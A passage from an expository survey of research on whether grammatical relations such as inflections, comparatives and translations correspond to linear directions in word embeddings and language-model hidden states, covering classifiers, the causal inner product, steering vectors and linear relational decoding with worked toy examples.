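Classifiers had the same problem. A linear classifier that assigned each offset to one of nine relations was almost always right, with an average F-score of 0.97 (the F-score combines precision, the share of accepted pairs that are correct, with recall, the share of correct pairs that are accepted). But every test pair belonged to one of the nine relations. Vylomova and colleagues then trained a separate classifier for each relation and added random word pairs to the test. These classifiers accepted *turn : took* as a past tense and *have : works* as an *-s* form.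 They had learned which kinds of word belong in each position, but not that both words must be forms of the same verb.

To correct this, Vylomova and colleagues added false pairs to the training data. Some were true pairs in reverse order, and others took their second word from another pair of the same relation. These recombined pairs have the right word classes, so a classifier cannot reject them by class alone.

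| Relation | Precision without false pairs | Precision with false pairs | Recall without false pairs | Recall with false pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb to *-s* form | 0.75 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Verb to past tense | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| *-s* form to past tense | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Singular to plural | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Whole to part | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
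| Adding *re-* | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

For the verb inflections, precision rose with little loss of recall. Words with *re-* remained difficult, partly because some have changed in meaning. For example, *union* appears mostly in contexts about trade unions, and *reunion* in contexts about social gatherings.

A classifier can also succeed by memorising words. If *animal : cat* and *animal : dog* are both in the training data, it can learn to accept anything that follows *animal*. Vylomova and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with no words shared between training and test. As they added more random pairs to the test, precision fell quickly for classifiers trained without false pairs. Classifiers trained with false pairs lost only a little precision, but they missed many more true pairs.

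These experiments are good evidence that the offsets of inflections contain information about the pairing itself. They are weaker evidence that the offsets are parallel, because the classifiers trained with false pairs were nonlinear. A nonlinear classifier can accept offsets that point in several directions, or reject a shuffled pair because its offset is too long.

### Looking for a subspace where offsets agree

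Offsets that are nearly perpendicular in the full space may be closer to parallel in a subspace. A word's hidden state also contains information about its spelling, frequency and context, which can hide a regular change in meaning or form.

In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) derived a subspace from the attention heads of the language model Llama-2-7b, which move information from one position in the text to another. Earlier work had found that some heads copy the meanings of words and others copy their exact tokens. Feucht and colleagues summed the matrices that determine what 80 of the meaning-copying heads read and write, multiplied each word's hidden state by the sum, and tested analogies on the results. On relations such as country and capital, accuracy reached 80%, compared with 47% for the unaltered hidden states. Reducing the matrix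 to a subspace of 256 of its 4,096 dimensions did not lower accuracy.

For most changes of spelling, such as *code* to *coding*, the token-copying heads worked better. For comparatives, superlatives and adverbs, however, neither group of heads did better than the sum of all the model's heads. The test allowed the question words as answers, so a correct answer is stronger evidence than usual that the offsets are similar. But it searched only the words in each task and had no shuffled baseline, so part of the gain could come from a clearer separation of word classes.

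Feucht and colleagues did not choose the subspace by looking for parallel offsets. This matters because such a search is almost certain to succeed when there are fewer pairs than dimensions, even if the pairs are wrong. If the offsets are linearly independent, some vector w has a dot product of exactly 1 with each of them, so their projections onto w are equal. For example, the swapped toy offsets (1, 8) and (3, 0) have a cosine of 0.12, but both have a dot product of 1 with (1/3, 1/12). A subspace fitted to the offsets therefore has to be tested on new pairs and on shuffled ones.

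### A zero error that random vectors can match

The same problem affects a recent finding that inflections are perfectly linear. Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, join the vectors of two words end to end, so that two GloVe vectors of 300 entries become one vector e of 600. They call a relation linearly encoded if there is a matrix M for which M e = 0 when the words are related and only then. To measure how close a relation comes, they look for the M that minimises

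Σ |M e|² over the related pairs, subject to |M e|² ≥ 1 for every unrelated pair

and divide the minimum by the number of related pairs. They extended each BATS relation to 100 pairs or more and treated every other combination of a first and a second word as unrelated. All inflections and derivations had an error of 0 in GloVe, RoBERTa and ModernBERT.

But they fitted and scored M on the same pairs, and the toy adjectives show why this matters. Joining the vectors for *easy* and *easiest* end to end gives (2, 1, 4, 5), and joining those for *lucky* and *luckiest* gives (1, 5, 3, 9). A single row is enough for M here, and the table compares two candidates.

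| Pair | Row (−17, −2, 9, 0) | Row (2, −1, −2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| *easy : easiest* | 0 | 0 |
| *lucky : luckiest* | 0 | 0 |
| *easy : luckiest* | −9 | 6 |
| *lucky : easiest* | 9 | −6 |
| *happy : happiest* (not used in fitting) | −18 | 0 |

Both rows have zero error on the first two pairs and reject the false ones. Only the second row reflects the constant offset, and only it accepts *happy : happiest*. The first row's value for this true pair is twice as far from zero as its values for the false pairs. A row can also give 0 for wrong pairs. For example, the row (−11, −5, 9, 0) gives 0 for *easy : luckiest* and *lucky : easiest*, and 9 and −9 for the true pairs.

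The same argument applies to the real data. With 100 to 200 related pairs, each row of M has to be perpendicular to at most about 200 vectors in a space of 600 dimensions, which leaves about 400 dimensions to choose from. If every word has one partner and no word vector is a linear combination of the others, then no unrelated pair is a linear combination of related pairs. There is therefore a row that gives zero for every related pair and a nonzero value for every unrelated pair. Multiplying that row by a large enough number meets the condition |M e|² ≥ 1 and leaves the zeros unchanged.

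Random vectors of 300 entries almost certainly meet these conditions. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues' method restricts the choice of M, but it still leaves about 100 suitable directions for GloVe with 200 pairs, and more for the longer vectors of the other two models. We should therefore expect an error of zero from almost any vectors, including random ones, so it is not evidence that inflections are linear.

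The errors above zero are also hard to interpret, because some follow from the word list alone. Suppose the list of countries and languages contains *UK : English*, *India : English* and *India : Hindi*, and counts *UK : Hindi* as unrelated. In joined vectors,

(UK, Hindi) = (UK, English) − (India, English) + (India, Hindi)

whatever the embedding, because the India and English parts cancel. If M gave zero for all three related pairs, it would also give zero for *UK : Hindi*, which the definition forbids. The lengths of M e for the three related pairs must add up to at least 1, so their squares must add up to at least 1/3.

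An error is unavoidable only when a chain of shared partners connects two words that the list treats as unrelated. If India had many languages but shared none of them with another country, no chain would connect an unrelated pair, so having several partners would not force an error. One of the derivational relations appears to be of this kind. It has 202 related and 20,200 unrelated pairs, which is what results when 101 words have two partners each and share none of them, and its error was also zero.

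Such chains could also explain why Nedumpozhimana and colleagues found that *India : Hindi* and *India : Malayalam* fit better than *India : English*. They suggest that English is less closely associated with India in the embeddings. If we add *India : Malayalam* to the three pairs above, the smallest possible total error is 0.40 for any embedding in which the five word vectors are independent. Each English pair contributes 0.16, but the Hindi and Malayalam pairs contribute only 0.04 each, because both chains from the UK pass through English. The definition alone would therefore produce the same contrast.

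The reported average errors fit this explanation. They are similar across very different models, at 0.45 to 0.47 for facts and 0.81 to 0.92 for dictionary relations. The part–whole relation, in which many words share partners, has errors of 1.11 to 1.30, while one type of antonym with fewer shared partners has errors of about 0.33. Real differences between embeddings may still contribute, but the size of the error does not show how much comes from them and how much from the structure of the list.

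Testing M on pairs left out of the fit would show whether it had captured a rule, and fitting it to shuffled pairs would show how much the correct pairing matters. A third control is to replace the embeddings with random vectors of the same length. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) trains each of its probes a second time on such vectors and subtracts the resulting score. If this control were applied to the inflections, the error would be zero for both the embeddings and the random vectors.

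## Testing the direction in a language model's predictions

The tests so far compare word vectors with one another. A language model also uses its unembeddings to predict the next word, so if superlatives have a direction, it should affect the probability the model assigns to *easiest*. We can calculate this effect exactly at the last step of the computation.

### From an offset to a probability

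Let h be the final hidden state and u(w) the unembedding of a token w. The model gives w the probability exp(h · u(w)) / Z, where Z is the sum of the same exponential over the whole vocabulary. In the ratio of two probabilities, Z cancels:

P(easiest) / P(easy) = exp(h · u(easiest)) / exp(h · u(easy))

P(easiest) / P(easy) = exp(h · u(easiest) − h · u(easy))

log [P(easiest) / P(easy)] = h · (u(easiest) − u(easy))

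The left side of the last line is the log-odds of the two words, and the bracketed term on the right is their offset. In the toy space, *lucky* and *luckiest* have the same offset as *easy* and *easiest*, so the hidden state that made *easiest* 7.4 times as probable as *easy* also makes *luckiest* 7.4 times as probable as *lucky*.

Park and colleagues' first theorem generalises this. If every offset of a transformation is a positive multiple of one direction r, the log-odds of each pair equal α(h · r), where α is a positive number that depends on the pair. A single linear probe, r, therefore predicts which word of each pair the model gives the higher probability. The theorem concerns only the relative probability of the two words in a pair, and it holds even when both are very improbable.

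A probe trained on text can pick up properties that correlate with the intended one. For example, if French texts were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could partly measure gender. The offset from *king* to *roi* avoids this problem because both words are masculine.

### Changing one property and leaving another alone

Adding a vector s to the hidden state changes the log-odds of a pair by s · (offset of the pair). A second invented example shows why using the offset itself as s can fail. In this example, *king* is at (1, 1), *queen* at (3, 2), *roi* at (2, 4) and *reine* at (4, 5). The gender offset is (2, 1) in both languages, and the English-to-French offset is (1, 3) for both genders.

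| Vector added to the hidden state | Change in log-odds of *queen* over *king* | Change in log-odds of *roi* over *king* |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.2), parallel to the gender offset | +1 | +1 |
| (0.6, −0.2), perpendicular to the language offset | +1 | 0 |

The gender offset is the right direction for reading gender from the hidden state, but adding it also pushes the model towards French. Adding the second vector changes only gender.

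Park and colleagues call two properties causally separable if each can vary freely regardless of the other. Gender and language are separable, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't change into both languages at once. Their second theorem says that adding a vector raises the log-odds for one property and leaves those of all properties separable from it unchanged if the vector has a positive dot product with the first property's direction and a dot product of zero with the directions of the others.

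In two dimensions, one other property is enough to determine such a vector up to its length. LLaMA-2 has 4,096 dimensions, so it would take 4,095 other properties, all separable from the first and with linearly independent directions. Nobody has such a list, so Park and colleagues looked for a shortcut.

### A way of measuring angles that training does not provide

The shortcut is to choose a measure of angle under which separable properties are perpendicular. Training doesn't settle this choice, because a change of coordinates can alter the angles without changing any prediction, as in the stretched toy space earlier. Adding the same vector to every unembedding also leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) shows the problem in a network that processes images. The more unevenly a change of coordinates stretched the space,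 the more it changed cosines and nearest neighbours, even though the network still computed the same function.

The causal inner product replaces the dot product r · q with r · (M q), where M is a symmetric matrix that makes the result zero for separable properties. For the four royal words, the matrix with rows (0.4, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.2) does this. Multiplying the gender offset (2, 1) by this matrix gives (0.6, −0.2), which is the vector that changed gender alone. Park and colleagues prove that this is no coincidence. If enough separable properties exist, the M that makes their directions perpendicular also turns the direction for reading each property into the vector for changing it:

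s = M r

To find M, they make an assumption about the vocabulary. Suppose we pick a token at random, with every token equally likely. Learning that the token is French should tell us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Formally, if s₁ and s₂ are the vectors for changing two separable properties, the scores s₁ · u and s₂ · u should be uncorrelated across tokens. Let C be the covariance matrix of the unembeddings, which records how much each pair of coordinates varies together. The scores are uncorrelated when s₁ · (C s₂) = 0. If M is the inverse of C, then

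s₁ · (C s₂) = r₁ · (C⁻¹ r₂)

and the two requirements, uncorrelated scores and perpendicular directions, become one. The four royal words satisfy the assumption exactly, because each gender occurs once in each language. Their inverse covariance is 4 times the M above, which gives the same angles. If we remove *reine*, gender and language become correlated in this tiny vocabulary, and the cosine between the two offsets under the new inverse covariance is 0.5 instead of 0.

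Perpendicularity alone does not determine this matrix. In LLaMA-2, it leaves 4,096 numbers free, one for each dimension, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 because they had no principle for choosing them. They also tested the assumption and found that the scores for gender and for English-to-French were uncorrelated. But by the equation above, the covariance of the scores is the causal inner product of the two directions, so this test provides no information beyond what measuring the angle already gives.

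### 27 transformations in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. Their 27 transformations include verb forms, plurals, comparatives, superlatives, capitalisation and four pairs of languages. In the leave-one-out test described earlier, they projected each omitted offset, and the offsets of 100,000 random pairs, onto the estimated direction using the causal inner product. In 26 of the 27 transformations, the omitted offsets projected clearly further along the direction than the random ones. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as *bus : seats*.

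This is good evidence that the offsets share something, but they need not be close to parallel. With the inverse covariance as M, the projection of a random offset onto any fixed direction has a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.4, while the offset has a typical length of √(2 × 4,096) ≈ 91. A projection of 10 would be far outside the random range, but an offset of typical length with that projection would have a cosine of only 0.11 with the direction, or an angle of 84 degrees. A comparison with random pairs also doesn't rule out an effect of word class.

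The probe test used 218 French and 214 Spanish contexts from Wikipedia. The French-to-Spanish direction, estimated only from word pairs, gave mostly negative scores for the French contexts and positive scores for the Spanish ones. The gender direction did not separate the two sets. A direction estimated from word pairs can therefore work as a probe on running text.

However, the probe would work even if the offsets were not parallel. The direction is proportional to the mean offset, so by the log-odds identity, its score is proportional to the average log-odds of the Spanish words over their French counterparts. This average is positive in Spanish text and negative in French text as long as the model gives higher probability to the words in the text's language.

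For the intervention test, ChatGPT-4 wrote 15 contexts after which LLaMA-2's most probable next word was *king*, such as "Long live the". Park and colleagues added C⁻¹r to the final hidden state at strengths from 0 to 0.4. The gender vector raised the log-odds of *queen* over *king* but not those of *King* over *king*. The capitalisation vector raised only the second, and the French-to-Spanish vector changed neither. When the gender vector was added after "Long live the", *queen* became the most probable token at a strength of 0.2, and *king* dropped out of the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the strongest gender intervention made *woman* the most probable token and *queen* the second most probable.

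The change in log-odds is the dot product of the added vector and the offset, so it is the same in all 15 contexts. The contexts are therefore not 15 independent tests of that change. The lists of most probable words are more informative, because they depend on every token in the vocabulary.

Park and colleagues repeated the intervention with all 27 vectors, but they always compared the same two pairs of words, *queen* with *king* and *King* with *king*. For comparatives and translation, the experiment therefore tests only whether the vector has side effects on gender and capitalisation. They didn't check whether the superlative vector makes *worst* more likely relative to *bad*, or whether the French vector makes *roi* more likely relative to *king*.

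| Transformation | Projection of omitted pairs | Probe on text that differs in the property | Intended effect of adding the vector | Side effects of adding the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative and superlative | Tested | Not tested | Not tested | Tested |
| English to French, French to Spanish | Tested | Tested | Not tested | Tested |
| Lower to upper case | Tested | Not tested | Tested | Tested |
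| Male to female | Tested | Not tested | Tested | Tested |

Part of the missing result follows from the projections. Adding C⁻¹r at strength c changes the log-odds of a pair by c times the pair's projection onto r. If the pair *bad : worst* had a projection of 10, a strength of 0.4 would raise the log-odds by 4, multiplying the odds of *worst* over *bad* by about 55. The positive projections therefore imply that the vectors for superlatives and translations usually raise the odds of the intended word over the starting word in omitted pairs. But they don't show whether the intended word would become more probable than every other token, which matters for the text the model produces.

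### How much the choice of angle matters

Under the causal inner product, most of the 27 directions were close to perpendicular. The exceptions were mainly groups of related transformations, such as the ten involving verbs and the four language pairs. The pattern in LLaMA-2 was fairly similar with ordinary angles, which surprised Park and colleagues. The clearest differences involved word frequency, as described earlier, and language. English-to-French had little overlap with the other language directions when measured with ordinary angles, but under the causal inner product it overlapped with French-to-German and French-to-Spanish. It was nearly perpendicular to German-to-Spanish, which does not involve French.

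The choice between ordinary and causal angles mattered more in Gemma 2B, where only the causal angles reflected which properties were separable. Park and colleagues suggest that the origin may be meaningful in Gemma because it uses the same vectors as input embeddings and unembeddings. That can't be the whole explanation, because moving the origin doesn't change the offsets between vectors. Still, the comparison suggests that ordinary cosines may be unreliable in a new model even if they worked in another.

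### Perpendicular directions from arbitrary words

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object that the rescaling makes almost everything perpendicular. Using the inverse covariance amounts to whitening, which changes the coordinates so that the tokens vary equally in every direction. Their experiments concern a later paper by Park's group, which applies the same rescaling to categories such as *animal* and *mammal*. They found similar perpendicular patterns for joy and sadness, for categories filled with random words, and for random, untrained unembeddings.

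Whitening turns any three words in a plane into an equilateral triangle, unless they lie on one line, which is why the cosine for the royal words was exactly 0.5 without *reine*. More generally, whitening places all tokens equally far apart if there is at most one more token than there are dimensions and the vectors are affinely independent. Any two offsets without a word in common are then perpendicular, whatever the words mean. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* makes a similar argument with six letters sorted into invented categories called "bleggs" and "rubes".

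Real vocabularies are too large for this to hold exactly. LLaMA-2, for example, has 32,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions. Even so, random directions in n dimensions have a typical cosine of only 1/√n, which is 0.016 in LLaMA-2 and 0.022 in Gemma 2B. Golechha and colleagues therefore argue that near-zero cosines are evidence of meaningful structure only if they are clearly smaller than these values.

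Kiho Park answered some of these points in a discussion of an earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*. The plot for joy and sadness had not used an estimated vector for joy, and when Park estimated both vectors, their cosine was 0.22. Park's group also added a control in which they shuffled the unembeddings among the tokens. At first, the shuffled categories also gave perpendicular directions, because the larger category contained all the words of the smaller one. When the researchers estimated the vectors from separate parts of the data, the directions were no longer perpendicular for the shuffled tokens but still were for the real ones.

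That control supports the claim about categories, but it did not include comparatives or translations. For the 27 transformations, near-zero cosines are still weak evidence that the causal inner product has captured anything about language. Part of the overlap within groups is also expected, because pairs such as *accept : accepts* and *accept : accepted* share a word. A shared word can by itself produce a cosine of about 0.5, as in the comparison of metaphors.

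The objection is much weaker against the projections of omitted pairs. If whitening makes unrelated offsets closer to perpendicular, that can't explain why the offsets of one transformation point in similar directions. With random unembeddings and no shared words, the omitted pairs should project no further than random pairs do. The projections are therefore still evidence for shared directions, apart from the part due to word class.

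### Comparisons with random directions

A random baseline can also show whether the particular directions in the covariance matrix matter. In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tried to map the directions of Park and colleagues' 27 transformations from one language to another, in 17 models and four language pairs. They rotated one set of vectors to match the other, either directly or after whitening with the inverse covariance. For the baseline, they kept the amounts by which whitening stretches or shrinks the space but applied them along random directions.

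Real whitening beat the plain rotation in 50.3% of comparisons and random whitening did so in 51.0%, a difference well within chance (p = 0.95). The causal inner product had no measurable advantage for this purpose. But neither kind of whitening improved on the plain rotation by more than about 0.001 on average, so there was hardly any benefit to explain. The test doesn't contradict the theorem about changing one property at a time, because that theorem concerns a single model's predictions.

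Interventions need a random baseline even more, because for any pair of words, half of all random vectors raise the log-odds of the second word over the first. The size of the change should therefore be compared with the change from a random vector that disturbs the model equally. Sadeghi and Becker made this comparison on questions of general knowledge. They computed a vector from questions that a model could and could not answer, added it to the hidden state, and measured how often the model declined to answer. To equalize the disturbance, they adjusted the strengths until each vector changed the next-word probabilities on unrelated text by the same average amount.

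| Result of adding a vector | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain wrong answers: rise in refusals with the intended vector (percentage points) | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Uncertain wrong answers: rise in refusals with a random vector (percentage points) | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Wrong answers where the model sometimes knew better: corrected with the intended vector (%) | 11 | 3 | 3 |
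| Wrong answers where the model sometimes knew better: corrected with a random vector (%) | 6 | 6 | 9 |

The intended vector was much better than the random vector at producing refusals, but not consistently better at producing correct answers. Without that comparison, the 11% for LLaMA might have looked like a success. The corrections are also few, since this group contained only 33 to 71 questions per model.

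### Different directions for reading and changing

The formula s = M r implies that reading a property and changing it usually require different vectors. In the theory of Garg and colleagues, the vectors that store different features can be highly correlated, and so can the probes that read those features. A small angle between two storage vectors therefore doesn't prove that a model fails to distinguish the two features.

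Sadeghi and Becker measured how far apart the best directions are in practice. To get their range from a probe-like direction to m, the difference between average hidden states, they calculated

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ m

where Σ is the covariance of the hidden states within the two groups, I is the identity matrix and λ is a number they varied. When λ is small, the formula suppresses directions in which texts of the same group differ a lot, which makes w a good probe. When λ is large, w points almost the same way as m. Probing worked best when λ was about equal to the average variance within the groups. The best values for changing the output were 10 to 316 times that variance, much closer to m.

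The separation appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and property, and it persisted when the texts used for probing and for the intervention matched. The gain from adjusting the direction is less certain. For sentiment, a direction between the probe and m was 27 to 56% more effective than m, but with matched texts this advantage shrank in one model and disappeared in the other two. The study did not include comparatives, so it would be unwise to apply a particular λ to them.

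Acharya and colleagues found another difference between the two kinds of vector when they sorted the directions in each model's space by how much the unembeddings vary along them. In the four models they tested for this, the offsets between unembeddings lay more in the high-variance directions than the offsets of random token pairs did. Differences between hidden states lay more in the low-variance directions in all 17 models. Random directions also showed some of this effect, but it was stronger for the real transformations in 13 of the 17.

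We would expect this contrast from s = C⁻¹r. For example, if the unembeddings have a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along another, an offset r of (10, 1) gives s = (0.1, 1). The offset lies mostly along the first axis, while s, the vector for changing the property, lies mostly along the second. The agreement is only qualitative, though. Acharya and colleagues used the hidden states of words the model had just read, while the formula concerns the hidden state from which the model predicts the next word.

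### Why an added vector can fail

A vector can change the log-odds between two words by the intended amount and still produce the wrong word. Suppose the vocabulary is *king*, *queen* and *friend*, with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. *King* and *queen* have their earlier coordinates, and *friend* is at (5, 1). Adding twice the gender vector, (1.2, −0.4), raises the log-odds of *queen* over *king* by 2, as intended. But it raises *friend*'s score more than *queen*'s, and the probabilities become 32% for *king*, 24% for *queen* and 44% for *friend*.

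Park, Choe and Veitch, now with Todd Nief, acknowledge this problem in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. They point out that log-odds between selected words are not probabilities and propose a method called dual steering. Instead of adding the probe p to the hidden state, they add it to the average unembedding, weighted by the model's current probabilities. In practice, they change the hidden state in many small steps Δ, each of which approximately solves

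C(h) Δ = ε p

where ε is a small number and C(h) is the covariance of the unembeddings under the current probabilities. The 2024 method uses one covariance matrix that counts all tokens equally. Dual steering recalculates the matrix after every step and gives most weight to the tokens the model is likely to produce. The paper proves that the exact version reaches a given probe score with the smallest possible change in the predicted probabilities, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

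Dual steering was tested on verb forms and English-to-French translation in Gemma 3 4B, using hidden states from ordinary web text. One context ended with "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", where the model gave high probability to verbs such as *maintain*. Adding a probe for the *-s* form directly to the hidden state moved much of the probability to unrelated tokens, such as *to*, on the way to the *-s* verbs. Dual steering moved probability from *maintain* and *operate* to *maintains* and *operates*. Across the tests, it preserved the probabilities of unrelated tokens better than direct addition did.

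Direct addition worked better when the added vector was the difference between average hidden states. With this vector, the total probability of the relevant word pairs often stayed steady, although the ranking of other tokens could still change considerably. The improvement is consistent with Sadeghi and Becker's finding that such differences change the output more effectively than probes do. Neither study tested comparatives or superlatives.

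Both of Park's papers intervene on the final hidden state, where the effect on a pair's log-odds is the same in every context. Most other interventions add a vector at an earlier layer. The remaining layers process the altered state, so the same vector can help in one context and have no effect or do harm in another. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied this variation with Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality. For each set, he averaged the differences between hidden states for answers that did and did not show the behaviour, and added the average while the model answered new questions.

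The added vectors were more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions and when the two groups of hidden states were well separated along the average difference. Both can be measured before any intervention, and the first is close to the offset concentration score used for word pairs. Braun concludes that the vectors fail when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. The evidence is correlational and concerns behaviours, but it suggests checking how well the offsets agree before attributing a failure to the layer or the strength of the added vector.

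Braun also compared seven ways of writing the prompts from which he computed the vectors. The resulting vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well, so a successful intervention does not identify the one direction in which a model represents a property.

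## Comparatives, superlatives and other inflections across models

In static embeddings, inflections are among the relations that offsets capture best, and the offset helps more with comparatives and superlatives than with plurals. But English has few inflected forms, and offsets worked much worse on Russian noun cases.

Researchers can test transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, in a different way. They can give the model the text "The superlative form of easy is" and check whether the computation that produces the answer is close to linear.

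### A linear map from the model's own derivative

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, obtained a linear map for each of 47 relations without fitting it to word pairs. Let s be the hidden state at the last token of *easy* in a middle layer, and let o be the final hidden state, from which the model predicts the next token. With the rest of the prompt fixed, the remaining layers compute o from s by some complicated function F. Close to any one state s₀, a smooth function is nearly linear:

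F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀)

Here W is the derivative of F at s₀, also known as the Jacobian. It is a matrix that records how much each entry of o changes when each entry of s changes slightly. Multiplying out gives

F(s) ≈ W s + b, where b = F(s₀) − W s₀

The square root is an example with a single number. At s₀ = 4, the root is 2 and its slope is 1/4, so W is 1/4, b is 1, and the approximation is s/4 + 1. It gives 2.25 for s = 5, close to the true 2.236, but 26 for s = 100, where the true root is 10. An approximation made at one adjective could fail just as badly at another, so its accuracy on new adjectives tests how linear the computation is.

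Hernandez and colleagues calculated W and b for eight example words, each time with the other seven as worked examples in the prompt, and averaged the results. The map predicted changes in the right direction but made them too small, probably because transformers rescale their hidden states to a standard size. In four relations they checked, the true change was 2.5 to 4.3 times the predicted one. They therefore multiplied W by a constant β, set to 2.25 for the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. This raised the map's average agreement with the model from 43% to 59%. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* that without β, the part of the prediction that is the same for every word dominates, so the map gives nearly the same answer for every word.

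The first test is faithfulness, the share of new words for which the map and the full model predict the same next token. The second, which Hernandez and colleagues call causality, uses W†, an approximate inverse of W. To change the answer from o to o′, they add W†(o′ − o) to the word's hidden state and check whether the model gives the new answer. They tested only words that GPT-J got right, on average about 60 comparatives, 70 superlatives and 61 past tenses.

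| Relation | Different answers | Faithfulness (%) | Causality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 98 | 94 |
| Adjective to superlative | 79 | 93 | 99 |
| Verb to past tense | 76 | 95 | 97 |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88 | 99 |
| Adjective to opposite | 95 | 69 | 86 |
| Word to first letter | 25 | 58 | 91 |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 6 | 31 |

The three inflections have some of the highest faithfulness scores among the 47 relations. Rewording the prompt made little difference for superlatives, where a second phrasing gave 92%. The low score for chief executives shows that a model can give the right answers without computing them in a nearly linear way.

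In the causality tests, the new answer always comes from another word in the same relation. A successful edit might change *closed* to *walked*, the past tense of a different verb, but it does not change *close* to *closed*. The 99% causality score for superlatives therefore shows that the hidden state controls which adjective appears in the superlative. It is not evidence of a vector that turns adjectives into superlatives.

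### First tokens and whole words

Both tests check only the first token of the answer. Of the 79 superlatives, 77 have a first token that no other answer shares, so a different superlative would rarely be marked correct. But a map that only copies the base form can be marked correct, for example if the tokenizer splits *vastest* into *vast* and *est*. Such splits may be common, since only 9 of the 50 BATS superlatives are single tokens in LLaMA-2, although GPT-J splits words differently.

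In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied the map for each relation to the words of every other relation and found a sign of this problem. The map for finding a word's first letter also worked well on superlatives. They attribute this to many superlatives beginning with the same token as the base adjective.

Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, counted how often a map of this kind produced the full word and how often only its stem. They used the BATS pairs and GPT-J, but kept only the matrix and dropped b:

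| Relation | Full form | Stem only | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun to plural | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Verb to noun in *-tion* | 23 | 11 | 9 |
| Adjective to noun in *-ness* | 7 | 35 | 6 |

Copying can't explain the success on plurals, where the map even produced irregular forms such as *children* and *women*. For nouns ending in *-ness*, most outputs were only stems, which a first-token test can count as correct. Xia and Kalita did not test comparatives because of a data preparation problem. Superlatives may resemble the *-ness* nouns more than the plurals, because the tokenizer splits so many of them. Faithfulness of 93% is good evidence that a linear map identifies the adjective being inflected, but weaker evidence that it adds the ending.

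### What the matrix contributes

Hernandez and colleagues also tried the simplest alternative to a matrix, which is to add the average difference between o and s to the hidden state of each new word. It was much less faithful than the full map. Xia and Kalita reached the same conclusion for inflections and derivations, and found that the matrix alone could do nearly all the work:

| Model and relations | Matrix and constant vector (%) | Matrix alone (%) |
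|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 14 inflections and derivations in English | 95 | 90 |
| GPT-J, other BATS relations | 61 | 40 |
| Llama-7b, plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese | 68 | 56 |
| Llama-7b, colours of things in the same four languages | 70 | 19 |

They conclude that models encode word formation by multiplication instead of addition. If they are right, this would be a serious objection to the idea that an inflection is a direction. But for two reasons, these results don't rule out a constant offset.

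One reason that adding a vector to s could fail is that s and o come from different layers. Between those layers, the model may change how it stores everything about the word, not only its ending. Suppose a matrix T converts s, the middle-layer state of *easy*, into the last-layer vector for *easy*, and adding a constant b then gives the vector for *easiest*. The whole computation is T s + b. Adding a vector to s would fail because it leaves out T, even though the offset within the last layer is exactly constant.

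The other reason is that a matrix can imitate a constant offset if all the hidden states have a part in common. Write μ for that shared part. Then

W s = W(s − μ) + W μ

and the last term is the same for every word. In the toy space, we can give every word a third coordinate of 1, so that *easy* is at (2, 1, 1). The matrix with rows (1, 0, 2), (0, 1, 4) and (0, 0, 1) takes *easy* to (4, 5, 1) and *lucky* to (3, 9, 1). It adds (2, 4, 0) to both, without any separate constant vector. To find out whether this happens in GPT-J, one could split each prediction into these two terms and see whether the constant one produces the ending.

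### An added vector for the past tense

Addition works better late in the computation and at the position where the model predicts the next word. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Both add a vector to the hidden state. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) applied a model's unembeddings to its hidden state after every layer to track how the prediction changed. When GPT2-Medium was prompted for the capital of Poland, its leading token was *Poland* in layers 15 to 18 and *Warsaw* from layer 19 on. On average, verbs and their past tenses followed the same pattern, and the switch typically happened when a feed-forward part added its vector.

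Merullo and colleagues then took such a vector from a single past-tense prompt and used it on other verbs. They gave the model a repeating list of three random words and a verb, which led it to predict the verb but contained no cue for the past tense. In the last few layers, they replaced each feed-forward output with the stored vector.

The correct past tense rose from about seventh place to third for regular verbs and from about sixth to third for irregular ones, as measured by average reciprocal rank. It became the most probable token for only 7.8% of the verbs, compared with 53.5% of the words in a capitalisation task and 21.3% of the capital cities. The vector had no real effect on 19% of the verbs. The researchers had removed every verb whose past tense begins with the same token as its present tense, so copied stems did not inflate these scores.

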